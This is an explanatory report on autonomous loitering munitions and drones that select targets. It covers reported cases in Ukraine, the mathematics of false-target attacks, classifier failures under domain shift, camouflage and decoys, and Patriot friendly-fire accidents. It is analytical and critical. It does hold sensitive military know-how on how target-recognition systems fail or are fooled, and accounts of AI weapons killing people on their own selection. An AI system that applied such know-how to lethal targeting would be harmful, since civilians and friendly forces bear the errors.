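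Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports Kokhanovskyy's account of an attack about two years earlier near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. He said ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area, then switched to a mode he called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software searched for targets and attacked them. Nobody could see video or send commands. According to his account, piloted drones visited the area afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

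People set the area and the number of aircraft but seem to have put almost no limits on the class of target, since Kokhanovskyy said that everything the drones saw would die. A detection network can recognize only the classes it has learned, so "everything" presumably meant everything on its class list, which is not public. If the list included people, the drones had no obvious way to distinguish a soldier from a civilian who had stayed behind, and the mandate would have depended entirely on the area being free of civilians.

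Ten munitions hit perhaps three targets, a more modest result than the description suggests. The others may have missed, found nothing or struck the same truck. Nobody watched the attacks, so Kokhanovskyy's side inferred the results from what lay in the area later, on a front line where artillery and other drones were also killing people.

The story depends entirely on his account. Gerald Mako writes in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Kyiv has not confirmed it and probably won't, because Ukraine officially fields no systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. Mako adds that drones without a data link leave few operator logs or video recordings, so later investigators may have little to check.

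Kokhanovskyy also has a stake in the matter. He thinks Ukraine should relax its rules on autonomous targeting, and he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step, according to another piece in Small Wars Journal. But he was admitting to something that fits poorly with his country's stated policy, and he did not claim a great success. His company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. One academic New Scientist consulted concluded that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping humans involved.

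The date is also somewhat uncertain. Chase Tactical's *Ukraine’s AI ‘Terminator’ Drones Score First Autonomous Kills* places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, while Mako dates it to around mid-2024. Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 its troops were mostly defending Chasiv Yar. The mismatch may just be loose phrasing, but no published records exist to check it against.

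Tom's Hardware calls the interview the most compelling evidence so far that people have died at the sole discretion of an AI. It is better evidence than that from Libya, because someone with first-hand knowledge described the mode the drones flew in. The test probably happened roughly as he described, but the number of people it killed is much less certain.

### Seven drones that left their route

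CSIS describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us on a planned mission detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their route, formed a circle and began a coordinated attack. If this account is correct, the machines chose both the area to attack and the targets within it, although people would normally specify the area in advance.

The strongest physical evidence for the V2U's independence, the missing modem, comes from drones that Ukraine recovered five or six months after the May attack. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried modems, so the drones in the May attack may well have carried them too, in which case an operator could have redirected the group.

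The drones have painted markings on their wings and may coordinate by recognising these on camera, but CSIS calls this an inference from photographs. Overall, CSIS judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, which seems fair for the versions from late 2025.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a group of about six Molniya drones approached the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One was heading for a petrol station but hit a wall first and exploded, killing three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

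The New York Times reported on August 24 that Ukrainian investigators, officers and drone experts believed the drone had been choosing its own target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons. No single finding proves that they are right, since each has another possible explanation.

| Finding | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas, and no radio signals from the group | No operator was steering | The drones were flying to stored positions |
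| A camera and a Jetson Orin module | The drone processed images on board | Terminal guidance, or navigation by terrain images |
| Terrain images in the module's memory | The drone could navigate without satellites | The same images would serve a drone that selects nothing |
| Readable code showing the kinds of target it had learned to attack | The drone could recognise a class of objects | Engineers may have loaded the software without relying on it |

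The findings are much stronger evidence together than separately. CSIS and similar bodies have documented the Molniya's terminal guidance for some time, but it requires an operator to mark the target over a link to the drone. A drone with image-recognition software and no antenna is therefore unlikely to have been using ordinary terminal guidance. It might still have been flying to a stored position, with the recognition software idle or installed only as an experiment. The code makes this less likely, because developers have little reason to train a drone to recognize targets if it will only hit preset coordinates.

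The Nvidia module alone is weaker evidence of autonomous target selection than some of the coverage implied. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI, according to Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, but such experiments need not involve target selection. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* reports that Ukrainian analysts found the same type of module in a Shahed, a larger long-range attack drone, and concluded that it provided terminal guidance.

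Nearly all the technical conclusions come from one side in the war. New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones and photographed the module in each, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. The company said it does not sell them in Russia, though resellers offer them widely. Outside confirmation therefore covers the modules, but not the reading of the code or the claim that the fatal drone was built like the two in the photographs.

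If the Ukrainian reconstruction is right, people chose the petrol station and the machine was to choose an object within it, using software that had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. This delegates much less to the machine than using a Harpy does. With a CBU-105, a person also picks the place and the warheads pick the objects, but one dispenser covers a much larger area than a petrol station.

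The case also fits the American definitions awkwardly. The propane tanks at one named petrol station are arguably a discrete target group that the Pentagon's 2023 directive would let a semi-autonomous weapon attack. On that reading, the drone, which newspapers around the world called fully autonomous, would be semi-autonomous.

The three people did not die because the machine mistook them for a target. The drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station, The Insider reports, and it is unclear whether it had already picked out a tank when it crashed. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, puts two facts side by side in the headline that readers may easily take for cause and effect. A person sent an explosive drone to a petrol station where civilians were likely to be, and a better recognition network would not have changed that. (Who should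 answer for the deaths is a separate matter.)

Ukraine says Russia had been testing drones of this type in Zaporizhzhia since May. It also says it had found similar wreckage before the July attack, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna.

### Tests in Crimea and Sweden

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that the country's armed forces were also testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their targets independently. Meduza, which reported his statement, says no deaths from the tests have come to light. The statement is good evidence of the tests, since a minister would know and had little to gain by inventing them. But the public does not know which drones took part, what classes of target they searched for, how large their search areas were or whether they hit anything.

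Whether the tests break Ukraine's own rules is also unclear, because accounts of the rules differ. Mako writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, this would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukrainian drones already use. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans. Under that ban, Ukraine could let a drone choose which vehicle or radar to attack in Crimea, as long as the drone did not target people.

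The Swedish trial is easier to reconstruct, though headlines about it contradict one another. In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range at Karlskoga, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive charge on it. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026) gives the fullest account. Scaleout supplied the software, which ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small version of the Nvidia module. The drone was not strictly a loitering munition, because it dropped a charge instead of crashing into the vehicle, but it selected its target in the same way.

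Downing (2026) says in the headline of *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* that the drones need no human input or outside communications. InternetUA reports that a person pressed a button to start, people set the limits and watched the whole exercise, and a pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, mentions a map that people had drawn. These statements are compatible because the drone did not need the link to find, rank and attack the vehicle. The link was there in case the pilot had to take over, but the pilot did not intervene.

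Ranking targets by value adds a step that the simple confidence rule lacks. The network can classify one object as probably a truck and another as probably an engineering vehicle, but deciding which is worth more is a military judgement. People presumably made that judgement beforehand and stored it as a list of priorities. Scaleout lists a missile-launching vehicle and a command vehicle among the target types in its description of its tests at Karlskoga.

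The trial shows that a cheap computer can carry out the whole sequence at −18 °C, but it is weak evidence about performance in war because nobody was shooting at the drone and the organisers controlled what stood on the range. BAE Systems Bofors, which hosted the event, did not mention the hit in its press release. The term "NATO-backed" can also mislead. NATO's accelerator for start-ups, DIANA, selected Scaleout as one of its companies for 2025, but that does not make the drone a NATO weapon.

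British companies tested drones in Wales that found and tracked targets much as the machines at Karlskoga did. The eight quadcopters did this on their own, but a human had to approve the strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026).

### Why so many events are "the first"

Journalists and researchers have called at least three of these events the first of their kind. In 2021 several outlets suggested that killer robots had hunted people for the first time in Libya. Mako writes that the 2024 test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal systems against people, although the reports about Libya came out five years before Mako's. Bondar described Zaporizhzhia as the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. In *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*,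 Ruberry (2026) calls these the first deaths that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

Most of these claims can be true at once because each contains a qualification that readers tend to overlook. The 2024 test involved soldiers and Ukrainian drones, so it does not contradict a claim about civilians and Russian drones. Libya counts if an official report is enough evidence, but not if the writer requires proof of a death. The definition of "autonomous" matters even more. InternetUA points out that the Harpy could find and attack radars by itself in the 1990s, and Vincent observed that under a broad definition even a land mine is a killer robot.

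Some of the claims conflict. Before the strike on Zaporizhzhia, CSIS wrote that Russia kept refining the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". If those casualties came from attacks in which the V2U chose its own targets, then Bondar, who also works at CSIS, was wrong to call Zaporizhzhia the first case. She may have meant only that it was the first "documented" case, since investigators had much more hardware to examine there.

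The events also became public in a different order from the one in which they happened. The test near Chasiv Yar went unreported for about two years. Other armies may have run similar tests in secret, so any case described as the first is only the first to be disclosed.

### What is in routine use

Terminal guidance is the only form of machine vision either side has used on a large scale, according to Meduza. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya has terminal guidance. In September 2025, Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and roughly 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated loitering munition. A Lancet costs around $50,000. The Molniya originally cost about $300, and versions with better optics and a satellite link cost up to about $5,000.

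The Lancet shows how easily people overrate the autonomy of a weapon in routine use. One operator told an interviewer that in the last phase he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which then "takes over and does the job". The manufacturer's reports of Lancets hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones also suggested automatic guidance, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's. Their judgement suggests that investigators can sometimes tell from a weapon's movements whether a person was steering, despite Kallenborn's warning about its appearance. The flight path does not help much in determining how the target was chosen, since it may be the same whether a person or a program picked it.

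Ukraine also uses groups of drones that divide tasks among themselves using software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company. In a typical mission, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position and two others follow with explosives. A person marks the area and authorises the attack, and the software determines which drone strikes and when, according to The Decoder. Analysts called this the first consistent use of swarm technology in combat. It delegates timing and the division of tasks, but it delegates much less of the choice of target than the test near Chasiv Yar did, because the drones fly to a position that people already know about.

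In March 2025 Bondar told Nover in an interview that people she knew in the Ukrainian military found stories about AI warfare exaggerated and felt they were "so far from real killer robots". The V2U without a modem and the strike on Zaporizhzhia came later, so that remark no longer describes what is possible. It still seems a reasonable description of most attacks, in which a person marks a target on a screen.

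This could change without much new equipment. Fedorov told Resilience Media that Ukraine ultimately wants machine vision and AI on all its frontline drones. The Shahed that used a Jetson Orin for terminal guidance had the same type of module as the V2U, and both could process camera images. A drone like that may need little more than a trained network, a class list and a different setting to select its own targets.

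## How does searching an area change the chance of hitting the wrong thing?

The chance that a loitering munition attacks the wrong thing depends on how many false targets it passes over, as well as on the accuracy of its classifier, the software that decides whether an object matches the target profile. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts one false target in a hundred. If the munition passes over a hundred false targets, the chance that it rejects them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. On the other 63% of flights, it attacks something it should have left alone, unless it finds the right target first. The number of false targets it meets depends on where people send it and how much ground they let it search.

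Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked out the mathematics for "wide area search munitions", the American term for weapons like the abandoned Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) derives the chance of success. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) also gives the chance of a wrong attack. Becker (1986) had already used this approach in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis to model a salvo of anti-ship missiles searching for one valuable ship among randomly scattered escorts.

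### One warhead and one true target

In the simplest case, a munition with one warhead sweeps an area of A square kilometres once and attacks the first object it accepts. There is one true target, equally likely to be anywhere in the area, and false targets lie scattered around it at random. The calculation needs four more quantities:

- d is the average number of false targets per square kilometre.
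- q is the chance that the munition accepts a false target when it meets one.
- a = dq is the average number of false targets per square kilometre that it would accept.
- p is the chance that it accepts the true target when it meets it.

We first find the chance that the munition covers x square kilometres without accepting a false target by dividing the area into n thin, equal strips. If there are on average a false targets per square kilometre that the munition would accept, each strip has a chance of about ax/n of containing one. The chance of getting past all the strips is then (1 − ax/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−ax) as the strips get thinner, where e is about 2.718.

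The true target could be at any point along the sweep, so the chance of reaching it is the average of e^(−ax) as x runs from 0 to A. That average is (1 − e^(−aA))/(aA). The munition then has to accept the target, which it does with chance p:

P(true) = p(1 − e^(−aA))/(aA)

To find the chance of a wrong attack, start with an area that has no true target in it. The munition then attacks a false target with chance 1 − e^(−aA). Adding a true target prevents some of these attacks, because the munition may destroy itself on the true target before it reaches the false one. This happens when the munition would accept no false target before the true one but at least one after it. The chance of that is the chance of none before, (1 − e^(−aA))/(aA), minus the chance of none at all, e^(−aA). Multiplying by p and subtracting gives:

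P(wrong) = (1 − e^(−aA)) − p[(1 − e^(−aA))/(aA) − e^(−aA)]

Suppose a hypothetical classifier accepts 90% of true targets (p = 0.9) and 1% of false ones (q = 0.01), and the terrain has two false targets per square kilometre (d = 2), so a = 0.02. For a search area of 50 square kilometres, aA = 1 and e^(−1) is 0.368. The chance of hitting the true target is 0.9 × 0.632, or 57%, and the chance of hitting a wrong object is 0.632 − 0.9 × (0.632 − 0.368), or 39%.

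| Search | Hits the true target | Hits a wrong object | Hits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km², true target present | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| 50 km², true target present | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| 50 km², no true target | – | 63% | 37% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Making the area ten times larger makes a wrong attack about seven times as likely.

Only the product of d and q matters here, so very different weapons can carry the same risk. A camera-guided munition might encounter a hundred lookalikes in 50 square kilometres and have a 1% chance of accepting each one. A radar-hunting munition might encounter an average of one harbour radar in the same area and accept it every time. In both cases a is 0.02. Jacques calls this quantity the false target attack rate and reports that earlier analyses found it to be the most critical factor in the success of such weapons.

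### What breaks the assumptions

The formulas assume that the true target is in the area, but a commander often cannot know this. An old sighting can raise the chance of hitting the wrong thing as much as a poor seeker can. The radar truck in the earlier example moved every few hours. If there is an even chance that it has left a 50-square-kilometre area, the munition hits the truck 28% of the time and something else 51% of the time.

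They also assume that false targets are spread evenly, whereas real vehicles gather at junctions, depots and car parks. Jacques notes that a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will make far fewer false attacks than one looking for a command van around a highway intersection. With one false target per ten square kilometres instead of two per square kilometre, the hypothetical munition would hit a wrong object in only 3% of its 50-square-kilometre searches. A planner who used a district's average density of false targets could badly underestimate the risk along its main road.

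A loitering munition may also circle over the same ground, which gives it more than one look at each object. Ten circuits of a 5-square-kilometre area containing ten false targets give it a hundred looks. If there were no true target and each look carried an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of a wrong attack would be 63%, the same as for the large area. If the classifier always gave the same answer about the same object, the chance would stay at about 10%. The real figure probably lies between the two, since a new angle or a change of light sometimes changes the answer.

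The risk is lower when the area contains several true targets, because the munition is likely to attack one sooner and end its flight. In an example by Kish and colleagues with an average of five true targets and fifty false ones, the best setting gave a 79% chance of a correct attack and a 16% chance of a wrong one. The munition also has only one warhead, so it can make only one mistake, whereas a software agent can act many times.

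### Why a stricter classifier is not a complete answer

Raising a munition's confidence threshold, like narrowing an entry in an emitter library, lowers both q and p. A plot of p against q is a receiver operating characteristic curve. Changing the threshold moves the munition along this curve. A better sensor or better software improves the curve itself, allowing a lower q at the same p.

Kish and colleagues assumed a fairly good curve and a search area with one true target and an average of 25 false ones. The table gives their two main results, then a more permissive setting calculated from the same curve.

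| Accepts the true target | Accepts a false target | Attacks the true target | Attacks a false target | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 1.3% | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| 72% | 2.5% | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 38% | 61% | 1% |

The middle row has the highest chance of hitting the true target. Below it, the munition recognises the target more reliably but hits it less often, because it has usually already destroyed itself on something else. More caution therefore helps the attacker too, up to the middle row. Going from the middle row to the top one prevents about 12 wrong attacks in every hundred flights but also loses about five correct ones. Whether that is a good exchange can't be settled mathematically, and Kish and colleagues leave the limit on false attacks to the designer or mission planner.

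They also let the threshold change during the flight. With no limit on false attacks, the best plan is to start with a strict threshold and loosen it until, in the last moments, the munition accepts every object it meets as a target. This "go for broke" tactic, as they call it, follows from the goal they set, which gives no value to a munition that comes down unused and no penalty for a wrong strike. Varying the threshold improved the chance of success by at most 3.4% in this case, so an army would lose little by forbidding it.

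How far the munition searches matters more. In another of their examples, planners know roughly where the target is, but the munition searches out to ten times the typical error in that position. With one fixed threshold, holding false attacks to 20% cut the chance of hitting the target from 61.5% to 5.7%. Most of the search covered ground where the target almost certainly was not, though false targets were as common there as anywhere else. Success was much higher when the munition could stop accepting targets beyond a certain distance, which amounts to searching a smaller area.

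### Classifiers in unfamiliar places

So far p and q have been fixed numbers measured beforehand. Recent tests suggest that these measurements can be badly wrong when the surroundings change.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested networks that identify vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images, which are pictures of the ground built from radar echoes. On an old benchmark of ten military vehicles, a network was right 99% of the time. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle and left only a thin frame of ground around it, a network trained on those blanked images was still right 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Evidently, the ground contained much of the information needed to identify the vehicle.

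This shortcut causes errors when the scene changes. On a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types, accuracy was 96.8% in the kinds of scene used for training and 22.8% in new ones. Hiding the background raised accuracy in new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors. Choosing among 40 vehicle types is harder than accepting or rejecting a target, so these figures are not values of p or q. But they do show that a high test score may be a poor guide to accuracy in a new place.

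Systems that use ordinary cameras have similar trouble. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested one general-purpose classifier on 289 images of military vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine. The classifier was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. An average over the three would hide that it was wrong more often than right on the second.

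Several other tests use average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that depends on finding objects, labelling them correctly and drawing accurate boxes around them. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detection network on new military footage, including YOLOv5, which the Russian V2U reportedly uses. None scored above 10 on small objects (up to about 32 pixels on a side) seen from the air. In the earlier camera example, a vehicle 200 metres away was still below that size.

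This test is harsh in two ways. The networks had no military training, and the scoring penalized them when a box left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter for a munition. An army would train on its own images and should get much better results, but it would have to collect those images in the kind of region where it planned to use the munition. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) report in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* that detectors trained in one region do worse in others because roads, vehicle types, lighting and camera angles differ.

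Training on artificial images helps detectors in unfamiliar settings but does not remove the problem. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find civilian vehicles in infrared images from drones. The detectors scored 50.8 and 25.6 on two unfamiliar sets of images. When the researchers also trained them on artificial infrared images made from ordinary colour photographs of the new settings, the scores rose to 60.1 and 38.4. This method needs photographs from the new setting, which an army may have for a static front but not for a town it has just reached.

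Small changes in q have large effects over a big area. In the worked example, if unfamiliar terrain raises q from 1% to 5%, the munition still rejects 95% of the false targets it meets, but it hits a wrong object on 82% of its 50-square-kilometre searches and the true target on only 18%.

### Camouflage and decoys

The defender can also change these numbers on purpose. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on ground-level photographs of seven types of military vehicle. Camouflage cut its score from 86.6 to 56.8. Adding pictures with artificial camouflage to the training set raised the score to 69.9.

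The vehicles mostly remained visible, but similar ones were hard to tell apart. Since the set included both the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, a mix-up could mean attacking the wrong army. The photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, so an overhead camera might do better or worse. Researchers are also designing patterns to defeat detection software, and *VFACamou* (2026) reports significantly lower detection rates on several detectors.

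Camouflaging a target can endanger bystanders, because a munition that fails to recognise its target keeps searching and meets more false targets. If camouflage lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6 in the worked example, the chance of hitting the true target in 50 square kilometres falls from 57% to 38%, and the chance of hitting a wrong object rises from 39% to 47%.

Decoys work by adding false targets that the munition is very likely to accept. Suppose the defender scatters an average of four convincing dummies over the 50 square kilometres, and the munition accepts each one as readily as the real target. It now hits the real target 19% of the time, a dummy 63% of the time and some other wrong object 18% of the time. The dummies protect the real target and cut the risk to other objects by more than half, because the munition often hits a dummy first. As with radar decoys, this benefit depends on the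 defender placing the dummies away from civilians.

The seeker's error rate, q, also depends partly on which dummies the enemy builds. A maker can measure q against civilian trucks and farm machinery before the war, but not against a dummy that nobody has built yet.

### Why a whole salvo can fail together

Several munitions with the same classifier may make the same mistake about the same object, so their errors are not necessarily independent.

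Suppose four munitions search the same 50 square kilometres after the true target has left, with a = 0.02 as before. In one case, their errors are unrelated, and each munition has a 1% chance of accepting each of about a hundred false targets. In the other, their errors are identical. They all reject nearly all of the false targets, but the area contains an average of one that every munition always accepts, even after the first one has hit it.

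| | Errors unrelated | Errors identical |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong strikes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All four strike something wrong | 16% | 63% |
| None strikes anything wrong | 2% | 37% |

The average harm is the same, but when the munitions make identical errors, either all of them err or none do. This also makes testing misleading, because more than a third of trials with the second salvo would go perfectly, and the organisers might conclude that the weapon was safe.

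Real munitions probably lie between these extremes. Jacques gives an example with three types of false target. A munition accepts the first type 5% of the time, the second 10% and the third 20%. The types make up 60%, 10% and 30% of the false targets, so the overall chance of accepting one is 10%. A false target that one munition has accepted is more likely to be of the third type, so the chance that a second munition also accepts it rises to 14.5%.

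One safeguard is to have a second munition confirm the target before either attacks, but shared errors weaken it. Jacques simulated this safeguard with two munitions whose errors were unrelated. When false attacks were common, at 0.05 per square kilometre, confirmation raised the chance of destroying the target from 20% to 49%. When they were a tenth as common, it lowered the chance from 72% to 70%, because the second munition sometimes rejected a real target. If the two munitions shared every error, confirmation would prevent no wrong attacks.

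Jacques recommends sending munitions along different paths and from different directions so their errors are less alike. This should help when the error comes from an unlucky viewing angle, but it will not help much if the software learned from its training images that anything with tracks is a tank. Using different software may not be enough either. Shaya found that two networks with different designs and different initial training both relied on the background, and the one first trained on radar images relied on it more.

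A gap in the training images can have the same effect. Shaya trained a network on 40 vehicle types but included no images of ten of them from one steep angle. The network then labelled 89.5% of the images of those ten types from that angle as one of the other 30 types. Every munition in a salvo using that network would have the same gap.

### Errors that the formula leaves out

Jacques counts an attack on any of the mission's target types as valid, even when the munition mistakes one type for another. The formula likewise treats the object it calls the true target as one that people would want to hit. At least four kinds of error therefore lie outside it, and a perfect classifier, with p = 1 and q = 0, would not prevent them:

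- **A class drawn too widely.** A commander who wants to stop ammunition deliveries might set the class as "trucks". A munition that hits a bakery truck has recognised it correctly. The mistake was in the order.
- **A friendly or protected member of the class.** As with radars, a perfect match does not show who owns the object, whether its crew has surrendered or what stands beside it. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use the T-72 tank.
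- **A substitute for a lost target.** If a radar switches off and a Harpy resumes its search, the next radar it finds may belong to the class, but the commander may have had only the first one in mind when judging that a strike was worth the risk.
- **A mandate overtaken by events.** A ceasefire may begin, friendly troops may enter the area, or refugees may stop beside the target. The order was sound at launch and is wrong by the time of the strike.

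The third kind can also lead to an ordinary false-target error. Once the true target is gone, the munition spends the rest of its flight searching an area that has no true target in it. In the worked example, with 40 square kilometres still to search, the chance of a wrong attack is 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55%.

The fourth kind depends on time much as false targets depend on area. If something that should cancel the strike happens on average once every 20 hours, it has a 2.5% chance of happening during a half-hour search and a 9.5% chance during a two-hour one. A faster munition could reduce this risk by covering the same ground in less time, but it would encounter just as many false targets.

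## What has gone wrong when weapons picked targets by class?

The public record contains very few cases of a loitering munition choosing the wrong target, but this is weak evidence about how often it happens. The munition destroys its sensor and computer when it strikes, and armies keep their mission logs secret. Outsiders examining the crater can rarely tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

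In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that researchers usually cannot determine whether a system is an autonomous weapon, because they cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. He and Bode built their catalogue from manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' factsheets, policy reports and news stories. These sources describe a weapon's general capabilities but seldom show how it operated on a particular occasion.

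Some of the best-known deaths are poor evidence about how machines select targets. An operator apparently chose the bus that a Harop hit in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016, and the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in 2026 hit a wall before it reached any target.

Better records exist for other weapons that sort objects by class, such as air-defence systems, anti-radiation missiles, anti-ship missiles and the automatic guns on warships. The table lists eight accidents in which the weapon either depended on matching an object to a class or kept flying after it had lost its intended target. Not all are pure cases of target-class autonomy, because in some a person approved the shot or pointed the missile at a signal.

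| Year | Weapon | Meant to attack | Hit | Deaths | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Exocet missiles | British warships | Container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* | 12 | Substitute for a lost target |
| 1991 | HARM missile | Iraqi gun radar | American B-52 bomber | 0 | False target |
| 1991 | Phalanx gun | Incoming missiles | American battleship, after locking on to its decoy cloud | 0 | False target |
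| 1996 | Phalanx gun | Towed practice target | American aircraft towing it | 0 | Friendly member of the class |
| 1999 | HARM missile | Yugoslav radar | House in Sofia | 0 | Lost target, no substitute |
| 2003 | Patriot | Anti-radiation missiles | British Tornado | 2 | False target |
| 2003 | HARM missile | Iraqi radar | American Patriot radar | 0 | Friendly member of the class |
| 2003 | Patriot | Ballistic missiles | American F/A-18 | 1 | False target |

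### The Tornado that matched a missile's profile

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Each battery tracks flying objects by radar, classifies them with software and can shoot them down with missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. But crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which might home in on the battery's own radar.

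At 2:48 in the morning of March 23, local time, two British Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on the screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator.

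The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, which examined the wreckage, flight data and witness statements from both countries. Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Anti-radiation missiles were a reasonable class to target, but the criteria for identifying them covered the many models available around the world and were "therefore very broad". A Tornado descending toward its base met these criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

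A missing reply is risky to include in a target profile because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, like an enemy missile, sends no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning. Ground staff had checked the encrypted mode before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that the equipment had answered any queries during the mission.

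The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though the omission may have made no difference that night, since a transponder without power would presumably have answered neither query.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that it was working apart from its headquarters, not that a machine was in charge. The crew's training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and covered little about false alarms. The board believed that if they had waited, the software would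 probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the same delay could have killed them if a real missile had been on the way.

The Tornado's crew had followed the published height and speed for returning aircraft. The planners who wrote those procedures had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries stood or which way their missiles would fly.

The American and British findings differ in emphasis. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed their procedures and rules, and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: its classification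 criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, isolation, and IFF procedures. A British minister told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Hansard, 2004). The British account seems more complete. A working transponder would have prevented the shot, but tighter classification criteria might well have prevented it even without one.

### Two errors among 41,000 flights

A week and a half later, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. This time the system had classed the jet as a ballistic missile, so tightening only the criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have saved him.

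The Washington Post's *Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement was much weaker confirmation if they were all relying on the same kind of software or on each other's data, just as a second munition with an identical classifier is a poor check on the first.

A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, as Hawley reported in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and operators' training did not include the warnings. The Army's inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

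The Patriot system's error rate depends on whether one measures it per engagement, per flight or per observation. By Hawley's count, American Patriot units fired on 11 objects during the invasion. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights that month, or 20,500 for every shootdown. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, which makes the error rate per observation tiny.

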